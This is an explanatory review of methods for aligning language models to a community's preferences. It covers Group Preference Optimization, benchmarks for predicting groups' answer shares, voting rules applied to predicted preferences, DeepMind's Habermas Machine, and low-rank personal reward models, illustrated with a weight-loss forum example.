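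Second, the groups all answered the same questions. As Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure, GPO trains on other groups' answers to the questions whose answers it must later predict for a new group. A very simple method could also use those answers, by predicting the average share among the training groups. This is close to what a pooled reward model would learn, and the baselines don't include it. Zhao and colleagues do show individual questions on which GPO's predictions change with the group, so it does more than average, but we can't tell how much of its lead would remain against this simple method. The forum's moderators will usually ask about new drafts that no other community has judged.

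### Why separate reward models and prompting did badly

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a separate reward model to each test group's 15 or 20 examples. They added a new output layer to the language model and trained the modified model to predict that group's shares. On both datasets, the reward models did worse than supervised fine-tuning, which trained the language model to produce answers in proportion to the group's shares.

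Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have overfitted, which means matching the few examples so closely that it predicted answers to other questions badly. Its new output layer may also have hurt it, since supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that can already answer survey questions. In the Nigerian test, both methods improved slowly as the number of examples grew. Both also take a lot of computation when there are many groups. In a test on individual people, Zhao and colleagues ran them on only one of 15 surveys, because training a model for each of about a thousand people was impractical.

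This is fairly good evidence that a community with so few examples shouldn't train a reward model on those examples alone. It is weaker evidence for GPO's particular design, because GPO had the training groups' data and the separate models did not. Low-rank personal reward models, which share most of their parameters between people, are another way to use other people's data.

Few-shot prompting, in which Zhao and colleagues put the group's examples into the language model's prompt, did even worse. It scored below the same model with no information about the group. They suspect that the prompt's format was too unlike the model's training text. The prompt was also inconsistent, since it listed full answer distributions for the example questions but asked for a single answer to the new one.

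*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that result. Researchers had usually estimated a model's answer shares from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, as Zhao and colleagues did with their unprompted model. Meister and colleagues compared this method with asking the model to write out the percentages. They used OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of opinions about books. Their prompts named the group and, in half the conditions, also gave its answers to five similar questions. They measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares.

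| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, probabilities of the answer letters | 0.55 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, written percentages | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Opus, written percentages | 0.23 |

GPT-4's estimates were worse than a guess of equal shares when read from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, but much better when it wrote out the percentages. Even when a prompt gave the exact bias of a coin, the probabilities for heads and tails did not match it. Few-shot prompting therefore probably failed in 2023 more because of the older models and this way of reading their estimates than because of a general weakness of prompting. Meister and colleagues did not run GPO, so it is unclear whether it would still beat a current model that writes out its estimate.

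### From predicted shares to a response

A model that predicts shares well can still lead to the wrong winner. Suppose 55% of the forum prefers A to B and GPO predicts 48%. With two options, the score for this question is 0.93, which is within the range of GPO's averages on OpinionQA. But a majority vote based on the prediction would choose B. A closely divided community needs a more accurate prediction than the alignment score might suggest.

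Once the shares are available, the simplest rule is plurality. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains models on pairs in which the preferred reply argues for the group's most common survey answer and the rejected reply argues for another. As with majority relabelling, the pairs favor the same answer whether 51% or 95% of the group chose it. Supervised fine-tuning in the GPO tests implicitly used a different rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its share behaves as if it picked one group member at random and gave that member's answer.

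Most other voting rules need more than first-choice shares. In the forum, those shares are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, which doesn't show that everyone who prefers A ranks B second. For the Borda count, GPO would have to predict pairwise results. Zhao and colleagues outline a way to do this. Each context example would contain two responses and the group's preference between them. The language model would then write n responses to a new prompt, GPO would predict the group's preference between every pair, and the user would receive the response with the highest win rate.

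The voting rule depends on how developers calculate that win rate. Averaging the predicted pairwise shares gives the Borda count, which elects B in the forum. Rounding each share to a win or a loss before averaging gives the Copeland rule, which elects A. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which to use in their outline. Developers can also compute a maximal lottery from the pairwise shares, but not an instant runoff, which needs full rankings.

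GPO's survey version can also predict the wrong shares when two answers are nearly identical, because it scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Take the dinner party in which 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant and 48% the Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors appear as separate options with the same score, the predicted shares are about 34%, 34% and 32%. The real shares would be 26%, 26% and 48%, because people who want Indian food have no reason to change their minds. The error happens to prevent vote splitting, since a Chinese floor still comes first.

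A welfare function needs a utility for each member, which a group's shares don't contain, but GPO can also treat a single person as a group. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 participants from each of 15 surveys, using 12 of a person's answers to predict 18 others, and GPO did better than the other methods they tested. They also describe a version that learns from ratings, such as 1 to 7. A community could use it to predict every member's rating of a response, then take the mean, product or minimum of those ratings. At 12 answers per person, though, forty judgments would cover only three members.

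The rule could also apply between groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats each country in Pew's Global Attitudes data as a separate group and scores methods on both alignment and fairness between countries.

### What language models can predict about communities

GPO's own tests used language models from 2023. CommunityBench, the Reddit benchmark from January 2026, tested 17 models on picking a community's preferred reply and on predicting how preferences were divided among the replies. The benchmark covers 12,149 cases from 6,919 communities. Reddit publishes only net votes, so Lin and Wei estimated the upvotes behind each score and converted them into shares. The shares are rough, since a comment can also get more upvotes because more people saw it.

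A model can predict a community's shares fairly accurately and still usually miss its favorite. DeepSeek-R1's predicted shares were the closest to the communities' on average, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.113, but its top prediction matched the community's favorite only 10% of the time, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Grok-4's shares were almost as close, at 0.114, and it found the favorite 35% of the time. R1 may often have predicted equal or nearly equal shares, which are never very far from the true shares but give little indication of the favorite.

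Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a similar effect in the World Values Survey. When they asked the model OLMo for the share of people giving each answer, without naming a country, its predictions matched Mongolia's results second best out of 66 countries and regions, even though it had seen almost no Mongolian text. This happened because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so any prediction that gives each option a similar share scores well.

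Liu and colleagues also compared the percentages a model writes down with the answer it would actually give. When three models predicted a particular country's opinions, the most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of questions. A community could therefore find a model's written forecast accurate and still get a model that answers differently. Mixing the written percentages with the model's answer probabilities raised agreement on the top answer from 72% to 96% across six models, but it also raised the error against real survey answers from 29% to 34%. Choosing among drafts with GPO avoids this problem because the final choice doesn't depend on the language model's own forecast.

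CommunityBench gave its models a profile of each community instead of a few labelled examples, so it doesn't test GPO directly. But its results suggest that examples help. The models predicted better from raw conversations than from a summary, and did worst with only basic facts about the community. This fits GPO's result that examples worked better without a description of the group.

### Newer methods for groups

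GPO uses whatever examples a group supplies. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead choose which questions to ask and which members should answer them. A language model trained on earlier respondents predicts each member's answers. For each candidate question, the system simulates the members' replies and estimates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about a set of other questions. It then asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

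To choose the members, a second network links people to their demographic traits and past answers, and clusters those who seem alike. The system asks one representative of each cluster, then uses the links to predict everyone else's answers.

Ding and colleagues trained the system on people from the US South and tested it on people from the West, using OpinionQA and two other surveys. On a US election survey, when the system could ask only 10% of the members in each round, it was 17% more accurate than the best alternative after one question and 13% more accurate after four. Using a language model to fill in the missing answers one person at a time did not consistently help, so the links between members seem to matter.

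This produces an answer for every member, so it suits a vote better than GPO's shares do. But the guesses are least reliable for some of the people a vote is supposed to protect. In one comparison, overall accuracy after four rounds rose only from 49% to 51% as the share of members asked rose from 10% to 50%. For the tenth of members whose own answers helped the predictions most, accuracy rose from 36% to 55%. A vote that counts guessed answers could easily misrepresent those members.

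Another approach is to build a stand-in for the group. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) prompt a language model to play up to 300 characters and have each answer a survey. A regression then gives most characters a weight of zero and weights the rest so that their combined answers match the real population's. Across 14 Pew surveys, the average squared error on unseen questions was 0.014, compared with 0.026 for a simpler set of characters. On one survey, replacing the fitted weights with equal ones more than doubled the error.

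The method needs more answers than GPO. In a test on three populations, it used 172 to 185 local entries for each and roughly matched a fine-tuned model that had used about 8,400. After Wang and colleagues refitted the weights, characters written for the United States predicted Hong Kong's answers better on average than characters written for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong characters did better on the questions where the two populations differed most. A method that borrows from other groups can therefore score well on average and still miss what is distinctive about the new group.

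*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also uses data from other groups. It trains a model on how answers change from one background to another, and reports needing up to 69% less real survey data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use no opinion data for training. They have a language model generate several perspectives within each demographic group, then combine the groups to estimate the whole population's answers. Weighting every group equally gave the best predictions overall. Weighting groups in proportion to their size did worse, partly because it gave more weight to groups with larger errors. This finding concerns prediction error, and doesn't mean that small and large groups should have an equal say in what a model does.

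### Few-shot methods for individuals

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that nobody had validated GPO on open-ended answers. Their method puts a few of a person's comparisons in the prompt and trains the language model to write what that person would prefer. Real data of this kind is scarce, so they trained on more than a million comparisons by synthetic users.

In a test with 1,500 synthetic users, FSPO's responses beat the original model's 83% of the time, or 90% when FSPO first wrote a description of the user. Few-shot prompting alone also helped, winning 63% of the time. Ordinary preference training, apparently without each user's examples, already reached 72%. In a study with 25 real people, FSPO won about 71% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a fine-tuned one. The human study did not compare FSPO with a model trained on pooled preferences, which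 would have been more useful for a community.

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi et al., 2024) adapts a reward model to each person with a neural process, a network that learns to infer a whole function from a few points. The network converts each of the person's comparisons into a list of numbers, then uses the average of the lists to adjust the reward model. Because the lists are averaged, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter here either. In the main test, simulated users chose between pairs of responses in which one was more helpful and the other more honest. Half the users always chose the more helpful response, and half the more honest one. A reward model trained on both types of user was right 50% of the time. With ten comparisons from a user, the adapted model was nearly as accurate as a reward model trained only on that user's type.

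An example is more informative about a group's preferences when people disagree about it. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how often the best possible guess about a user's type would be wrong after a single comparison. If helpfulness and honesty are unrelated, the guess is wrong 25% of the time. If their correlation is 0.7, it is wrong 37% of the time, and if they always go together, the comparison gives no information about the user's type. The forum's moderators should therefore judge pairs like A against B, on which the two camps disagree, rather than B against C, on which everyone agrees. Under a pooled reward model, B lost first place when B against C was left out. A few-shot model could avoid this by predicting the missing result, provided that it has learned from other groups that people who want encouragement and people who want numbers both like a response that offers some of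 each.

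## Consensus statements from one written opinion per person: the Habermas Machine and its predecessor

Group Preference Optimization starts from a dozen or more answers per group, whereas two systems from Google DeepMind start from a single paragraph per member, in which the member answers the question in their own words. Unlike a choice between two responses, a paragraph can give a reason, a condition or an exception. The systems use these paragraphs to write a statement that the whole group might endorse, for example on speed limits or the voting age. They work much like the last of Conitzer and colleagues' designs, in which simulated members choose among a language model's drafts. DeepMind's researchers tested both systems on the people who had written the paragraphs, so the main results come from real members' judgments.

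### From opinions to a statement

For the earlier system, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them into 746 groups of four or five. For each question, a group went through the same steps:

1. Every member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, receives the question and the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
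3. A reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft.
4. A welfare function combines the members' predicted scores, and the draft with the highest result goes to the group.
5. The members rate the statement from 1 to 7, once for quality and once for how far they agree with it.

One paragraph from each member is enough because of the reward model in step 3, which takes the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score. Bakker and colleagues trained it on about 10,400 pairs of statements. In each pair, one person had rated both statements, and the model had to predict from that person's opinion which one they preferred. It therefore works as a personal reward model for anyone who writes a paragraph, without further training. The group supplies very little data, but the system also relies on training data from 1,524 earlier participants.

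The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that participants had rated as well written. They ignored the agreement ratings because they wanted the welfare function to rank drafts that took a range of positions. The welfare functions were the power means, from the mean to the minimum, and the main version of the system used the mean.

### How the statements did

In over 70% of comparisons, the group agreed more on average with the system's statements than with those of an unmodified Chinchilla, whether or not Chinchilla's prompt included examples. Each person also rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the three other people in the group, and preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time. The figure was about 60% on topics that the training questions hadn't covered. These opinions are a fairly weak baseline, because the people who wrote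 them weren't trying to find a compromise.

The full system also did better than the same fine-tuned model showing the group a single draft without choosing among 16, but by a smaller margin. This comparison measures what the prediction and aggregation steps add. On questions that had divided the group, the full system found a statement 41% of the time that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The fine-tuned model did so 32% of the time, no more often than the prompted models. In a regression on individual ratings, choosing among drafts helped less than fine-tuning did, though the difference was small on new topics.

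Choosing the best of 16 drafts might also help in ways unrelated to the group's opinions. Members gave the chosen statements more top marks for quality, so the reward model may partly have picked drafts that almost anyone would like. The baselines don't show how large this effect is because they don't include a pooled reward model that chose from the same drafts without the opinions.

Bakker and colleagues partly addressed the problem by leaving out some members' opinions without telling them. On average, the excluded members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the members whose opinions the system used, though both sets of members gave similar quality ratings. The statements therefore depend on whose opinions the system uses. However, neither the drafting model nor the reward model received the excluded opinions, so the test can't show how much of the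 gap comes from the reward model.

### Why the welfare function made no difference

The case for treating alignment as social choice depends on the rule changing the outcome. To test this, Bakker and colleagues had the system choose statements by the mean, the product and the minimum, then calculated all three measures from the members' real ratings. If the rule mattered, the statements chosen by each rule should have scored highest on that rule's measure.

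No rule did best by its own measure, and the researchers found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one comparison, and that result was the opposite of what the rules were meant to produce: the statement chosen by the mean had a higher minimum agreement than the statement chosen by the minimum.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied member, so the rules tend to favor the same statements. In an example of this from their data, four people wrote opinions on whether to ban smoking in the home, and one wanted a ban.

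| Position of the statement | Members' agreement, 1 to 7 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home (full system) | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ban it at home if there are children (same model, one draft) | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ban it at home (Chinchilla with examples in its prompt) | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The mean, the product and the minimum all rank the first statement highest. Rules can disagree only when one draft has the higher mean and another treats the worst-off member better. All 16 drafts come from one model whose task is to write a consensus statement, so they may differ more in how well they are written than in whom they favor. Members also started on the same side of the question in about half the rounds of the main evaluation, which left little conflict for a rule to resolve.

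Group size matters too. If one member's agreement falls from 6 to 1, the mean falls by a full point in a group of five but by only 0.005 in a group of a thousand. Using the mean therefore protects a lone dissenter far better in a small group than it would in a large forum.

Noisy predictions also put the minimum at a disadvantage. Suppose five members agree equally with a draft, and the reward model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the five predictions then has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the minimum about 0.67, because a single bad prediction can determine it. The ratings used to check the results were also noisy. Participants rated everything twice, and 31% of those in the evaluations were too inconsistent to meet the researchers' reliability standard.

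Another problem is that the reward model's training compares only scores for the same person, so the data don't determine how one person's scores compare with another's. Suppose the model gives drafts D and E scores of 5 and 4 for a forum member who wants numbers, and 3 and 6 for a member who wants encouragement. The minimum selects E, whose lowest score is 4, over D, whose lowest is 3. Adding 4 to both of the second member's scores wouldn't change the training loss, but the lowest scores would now be 5 for D and 4 for E, so the minimum would select D. The mean selects E in both cases. Such shifts may be small in practice because everyone shares one network, but nothing in the training prevents them. This could help explain why the mean did better than the minimum at serving the least satisfied person.

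The null result is therefore good evidence that the welfare function matters little when a system chooses among similar drafts for a few people, but much weaker evidence about a large community with a real split or a system that uses the welfare function in training.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the successor, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* two years later. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system keeps the 16 drafts and the reward model conditioned on a member's opinion, but replaces the welfare function with a vote. It ranks the drafts by each member's predicted scores, then combines the rankings with the Schulze rule, so that near-identical drafts don't split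 the vote.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the change. A welfare function assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings don't require that assumption. They also remove the need to put different people's scores on a common scale, since adding a constant to all of one member's scores doesn't change that member's ranking.

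Like any vote based on rankings, this one ignores how strongly members feel. The minority therefore has to be protected by the drafts, which can combine several views, or by what happens after the vote.

In the experiments, the researchers ran the simulated election several times for each question and showed the members the winning drafts. The members ranked these themselves, and the Schulze rule picked a winner from their rankings. Each member then wrote a critique of that statement, which brought their writing to two paragraphs in total. The system produced new drafts from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members voted again.

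In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favor a later version because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 50 groups. After the critique phase, members ranked statements that used the critiques higher than statements that didn't.

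### Human mediators and the simulated election

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the best-known one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each as mediator. The mediator received training, read the others' opinions and wrote a statement, earning a bonus each time the group preferred it. Members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

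The machine beat amateur mediators by a modest margin, which would probably have been wider if the comparison had included the critique round. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the system took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. The machine's statements seem to have been at least as acceptable as those of a motivated amateur.

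The researchers also ran ablations, which remove or replace parts of a system. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The election includes both the personal reward model and the voting rule, so we can't tell from this result which of the two mattered. Bakker and colleagues' null result suggests that most of the benefit came from predicting what members would think, and little from the choice of rule.

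The Habermas Machine's reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, but after training on participants' rankings it made better predictions than a far larger general-purpose model working from a prompt. That comparison dates from 2024, and a current general-purpose model might well beat the reward model. The training data came from 2,473 people, and few communities could collect as much. With a good enough general-purpose model, the moderators of the weight-loss forum could build the whole system from prompts instead.

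### What happened to minority views

Group members started out on different sides in about 77% of the rounds in the three main experiments. To measure how much the statements reflected the minority's views, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the position of each statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of the group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the statement written after the critiques.

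So the system didn't just follow the majority, even though its voting rule is majoritarian. This is probably because the drafts were already mixtures of views. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement leaned toward the majority, which led the minority to criticise it, and their criticism made the revision lean less that way.

The measure is fairly rough, however. Its scores for opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions people reported, and it records only where a statement lies between two sides. A bland statement in the middle could score the same as one that set out the minority's objections. Outside raters found no clear difference between the first statements and those of human mediators in how well they included the minority's view.

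The members' positions also changed. The gap between the shares on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In a separate experiment, groups whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator didn't converge. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%.

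Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their views because the statements leaned toward one side. They consider the convergence a benefit, and it may be one for a citizens' assembly. But it makes it harder to align a model to a group's preferences, because the process that measures those preferences also changes them. The forum's moderators would have to decide whether their assistant should follow what members wrote at the start or what they endorsed at the end.

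### Predicted votes in place of real ones

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object to the role of the reward model. They describe tools for finding public agreement in terms of a "will matrix", a table of how each person judges each statement. Participants supply these judgments on older platforms such as Polis, whereas a language model infers them in the DeepMind systems. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no single will for a machine to discover. They would use the results to help people reflect, never as the basis for a binding decision.

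Prediction errors make the simulated vote least reliable when a group is closely divided. Suppose that three of five members prefer draft D to draft E, and that the reward model predicts each member's preference correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The predicted majority then matches the real one only 58% of the time. If four members prefer D, it matches 73% of the time, and if all five do, 84%.

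The errors may also affect some people more than others. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. These people's predicted rankings would count equally in the formula but would often favor the wrong draft. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that members can correct them, asking for more information when the model is unsure, and using voting rules that tolerate errors. The 2024 experiments don't test these proposals.

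The procedure in those experiments is a better answer. The members ranked the final candidates, criticised the winner and voted again, so the predictions only decided which drafts they saw. In a group of five, this answers much of Revel and Pénigaud's objection. But members can't choose a draft that the simulated election has already removed, and a large community will be tempted to skip the real vote because it takes everyone's time.

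Members might also try to game the system by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold. Rankings limit what someone can gain by exaggerating a score, but here the model infers the ranking from the written opinion, so exaggerating the opinion could change the ranking. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere opinions and that people might learn to manipulate it after repeated use.

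### Is agreement the right goal?

Other critics object to the system's aim. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement and turns deliberation into a private task. Participants write and rate opinions but never talk to one another. The developers also chose the questions, with a language model's help, and removed those they thought likely to provoke extreme views. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe says the system conflicts with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't hold that deliberation should aim at consensus.

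Tessler and colleagues reply that group members with different views can still endorse a statement, because they may accept it as a fair account of the discussion, including what remains in dispute. The follow-up defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and gives "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a possible form for a statement. The authors also accept that private exchanges may not build the trust and empathy that people can develop face to face, although privacy may make people more willing to say what they think.

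The reply shows that the system could report disagreement, but its training doesn't specifically reward doing so. The reward model learns which statements people agree with, so a frank account of a dispute will win only if members prefer it to a vague compromise. The authors warn that maximizing endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. For the weight-loss forum, such a statement might advise the assistant to be kind and accurate. Both camps would endorse that, but it wouldn't help the assistant decide how many numbers to give.

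To handle large groups, the follow-up proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would form a hundred tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then combine the statements of ten tables at a time. Participants could check the result at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first stage, even though a hundred people hold it.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to protect the least satisfied member while the system writes the statement. They represent each member with a language model prompted with that member's opinion. As the system writes word by word, a search scores each partial statement by the lowest probability any member's model assigns it, and keeps the partial statements with the highest scores. This applies the minimum to many more possible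 texts than 16 finished drafts.

They tested the method on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the least satisfied simulated member, which is lower when that member's model assigns the text a higher probability. The best search method averaged 2.9, compared with 6.4 for choosing the best of four drafts and 15.7 for the original Habermas Machine. However, the search optimized the same quantity that the test measured, and the original statements came from a different language model, which alone could raise their perplexity. No people rated the statements. In a separate check against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, likelihood correlated only fairly weakly with agreement. The study shows that the score of the least satisfied simulated member can guide the writing of a statement, but not whether real dissenters would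 be happier with the result.

### Reusing what members have written

Both DeepMind systems need a new paragraph from every member for every question. This is reasonable for a citizens' assembly with nine questions, but an assistant on a forum may receive hundreds of different questions in a week. One solution is to describe each person in a way that can be reused for new questions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the Habermas Machine, do this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They condense examples of a person's ratings into a short written description of that person's values, which a second model uses to predict the person's other ratings.

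Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, built a public platform where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then write an opinion, propose a statement and rank other agents' statements while the user is away. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze rule. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking. Until the agents update their rankings, the result includes votes that no person or agent has cast.

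The platform had hosted 140 discussions by May 2026, and its records suggest that much is lost when people stop writing their own opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.75 to others in the same discussion, on a measure where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.65 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Users could correct what their agents had written, but only 8 of 91 did. A vote among such agents may therefore partly count the language model's tendencies many times.

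Low and colleagues also compared ways of producing the final statement in ten of the discussions, using two language models as judges. Replacing the Schulze rule with a Bradley-Terry score fitted to the same rankings changed little. The two judges rated the Schulze winner as more representative of the agents than a plain one-step summary in 62% and 93% of the comparisons they could decide, and the Bradley-Terry winner in 57% and 88%. This agrees with the 2022 null result, although no people rated these statements either.

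The instructions to the writer made a larger difference. Two judges rated how easily someone could act on each statement. Statements from a single prompt that asked for a specific proposal scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the Schulze winner. The judges disagreed about whether the specific proposal still represented the agents. One preferred it to the plain summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so the members themselves would have to judge which statement represents them better.

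## Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: a vote among personal reward models

The Habermas Machine needs a new paragraph from every member for each question. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system in which each member completes a single round of comparisons, twenty in her experiment. The system fits a personal reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model then votes on the member's behalf whenever the language model answers a prompt. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues had outlined a similar design in their 2024 position paper.

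The system relies on low-rank reward modelling, which leaves only a few numbers to fit for each new member.

### From a few comparisons to a full ballot

Like Zhong and colleagues' method, low-rank reward modelling assumes that people give different weights to the same short list of criteria. A neural network turns each prompt x and response y into K numbers, φ₁(x, y) to φ_K(x, y), one for each criterion. These are the shared reward functions. A member's personal reward is a weighted sum of them:

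r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Developers first collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one. Using the Bradley-Terry model, they fit the shared functions and everybody's weights together. Nobody has to name the criteria in advance, because training finds the K functions that best explain how people's choices differ. The developers then freeze the functions. For a new member only the K weights are missing, and regularised logistic regression finds the weights that minimize

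Σ −log σ(w₁d₁ + … + w_Kd_K) + λ(w₁² + … + w_K²), summing over the member's comparisons

Here d₁ to d_K are the differences between the chosen and the rejected response on each shared function. The first term favors weights that predict the member's choices, and the second penalizes large weights with strength λ.

Suppose training on other forums has produced two functions (K = 2), one that scores how many numbers a response contains and one that scores its warmth. Ana and Ben, two new members of the weight-loss forum, each judge eight pairs of drafts. Four pairs differ by one point on numbers alone, and four by one point on warmth alone. Ana picks the draft with more numbers all four times and the warmer draft twice. Ben picks the draft with more numbers three times and the warmer draft all four times. With λ = 0.5, the regression gives Ana a weight of 1.04 on numbers and 0 on warmth, and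 Ben 0.51 on numbers and 1.04 on warmth.

| Draft | Numbers | Warmth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.09 | 1.01 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 2.59 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.09 |

Ana's ballot ranks the drafts A, B, C, as the forum's larger camp does, and Ben's ranks them B, C, A, as the smaller camp does. Neither has seen these drafts. The same weights would rank a hundred other drafts, so any voting rule can use the result. The penalty is needed because all four of Ana's choices on numbers show the same preference, as often happens when a member answers only a few questions.

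At eight comparisons each, the moderators' forty judgments would cover five members.

### How few comparisons are enough

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested low-rank reward modelling on three datasets. They trained one linear layer to turn an existing reward model's embeddings into shared functions, and chose the number of functions by cross-validation. They then measured how often the fitted model predicted a new person's choice between two responses.

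| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | Pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61% | 71% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 annotators | 50 | 60% | 66% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86% | 93% |

The usual figure of ten comparisons comes from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). They used the same weighted sum, but their system also chooses each new question by looking for the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the weights so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

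In the main test, language models played people with two traits each, such as a taste for short or for formal responses. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, the method scored 77%, 83% and 85%, so most of the gain came from the first ten. Variational preference learning, which feeds a person's answers through an encoder network, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. PAL, which places people in a shared space of preferences, scored 56%, 59% and 61%. The paper calls these scores win rates over the original model's responses in one place and a measure of prediction accuracy in another. With fewer than ten answers, the personal reward model was 10% to 15% better at predicting choices than a pooled one. A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers to do as well.

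Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons. The volunteers then preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 77%). The shared functions came from the simulated users, so some of what the functions captured evidently applied to real people too. But the study had no pooled reward model as a baseline, and a pooled model might also have improved on GPT-4o's defaults.

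*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from rerunning both methods on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. For new people in PRISM, LoRe was right 59.7% of the time and the pooled reward model 60.2%. LoRe also trailed on PersonalLLM, 88.6% to 90.5%, and led only on the Reddit summaries, by at most two percentage points. Shenfeld and colleagues' method fell from 94% for simulated users in its training data to 81% for new ones.

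Lee and colleagues blame the use of a single best estimate of each person's weights, which gives an estimate from three answers the same confidence as one from thirty. Their method fits a range of plausible weights and uses patterns common to many users. It beat the pooled model on PRISM by 1.4 points.

Each team compared its own method with rivals, and their setups differed. Bose and colleagues started from a model that already predicted human preferences, while Lee and colleagues started from a small general-purpose model. So for real people, a handful of comparisons may give a ten-point advantage over pooling or almost none. The simulated results are more consistent about the number of answers needed, but simulated people with two traits are much easier to describe with a few weights than real people are.

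### From ballots to a response

In Freedman's pipeline, the language model doesn't need further training. For each prompt, the system goes through four steps:

1. The language model drafts a varied set of candidate responses.
2. The operator draws a jury from the available personal reward models.
3. Each reward model on the jury scores the candidates and ranks them.
4. A voting rule picks the winner, which goes to the user.

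The vote takes little compute because the network computes the K shared functions once for each candidate, and every juror's score is then a sum of K terms.

The method is "adaptive" because it can be updated when a community's values change. The operator asks new participants some of the original comparison questions, fits their weights and adds them to the pool. The shared functions stay the same, so an update takes far fewer resources than training a reward model again. For the forum, this would mean asking a few new regulars for twenty comparisons each year.

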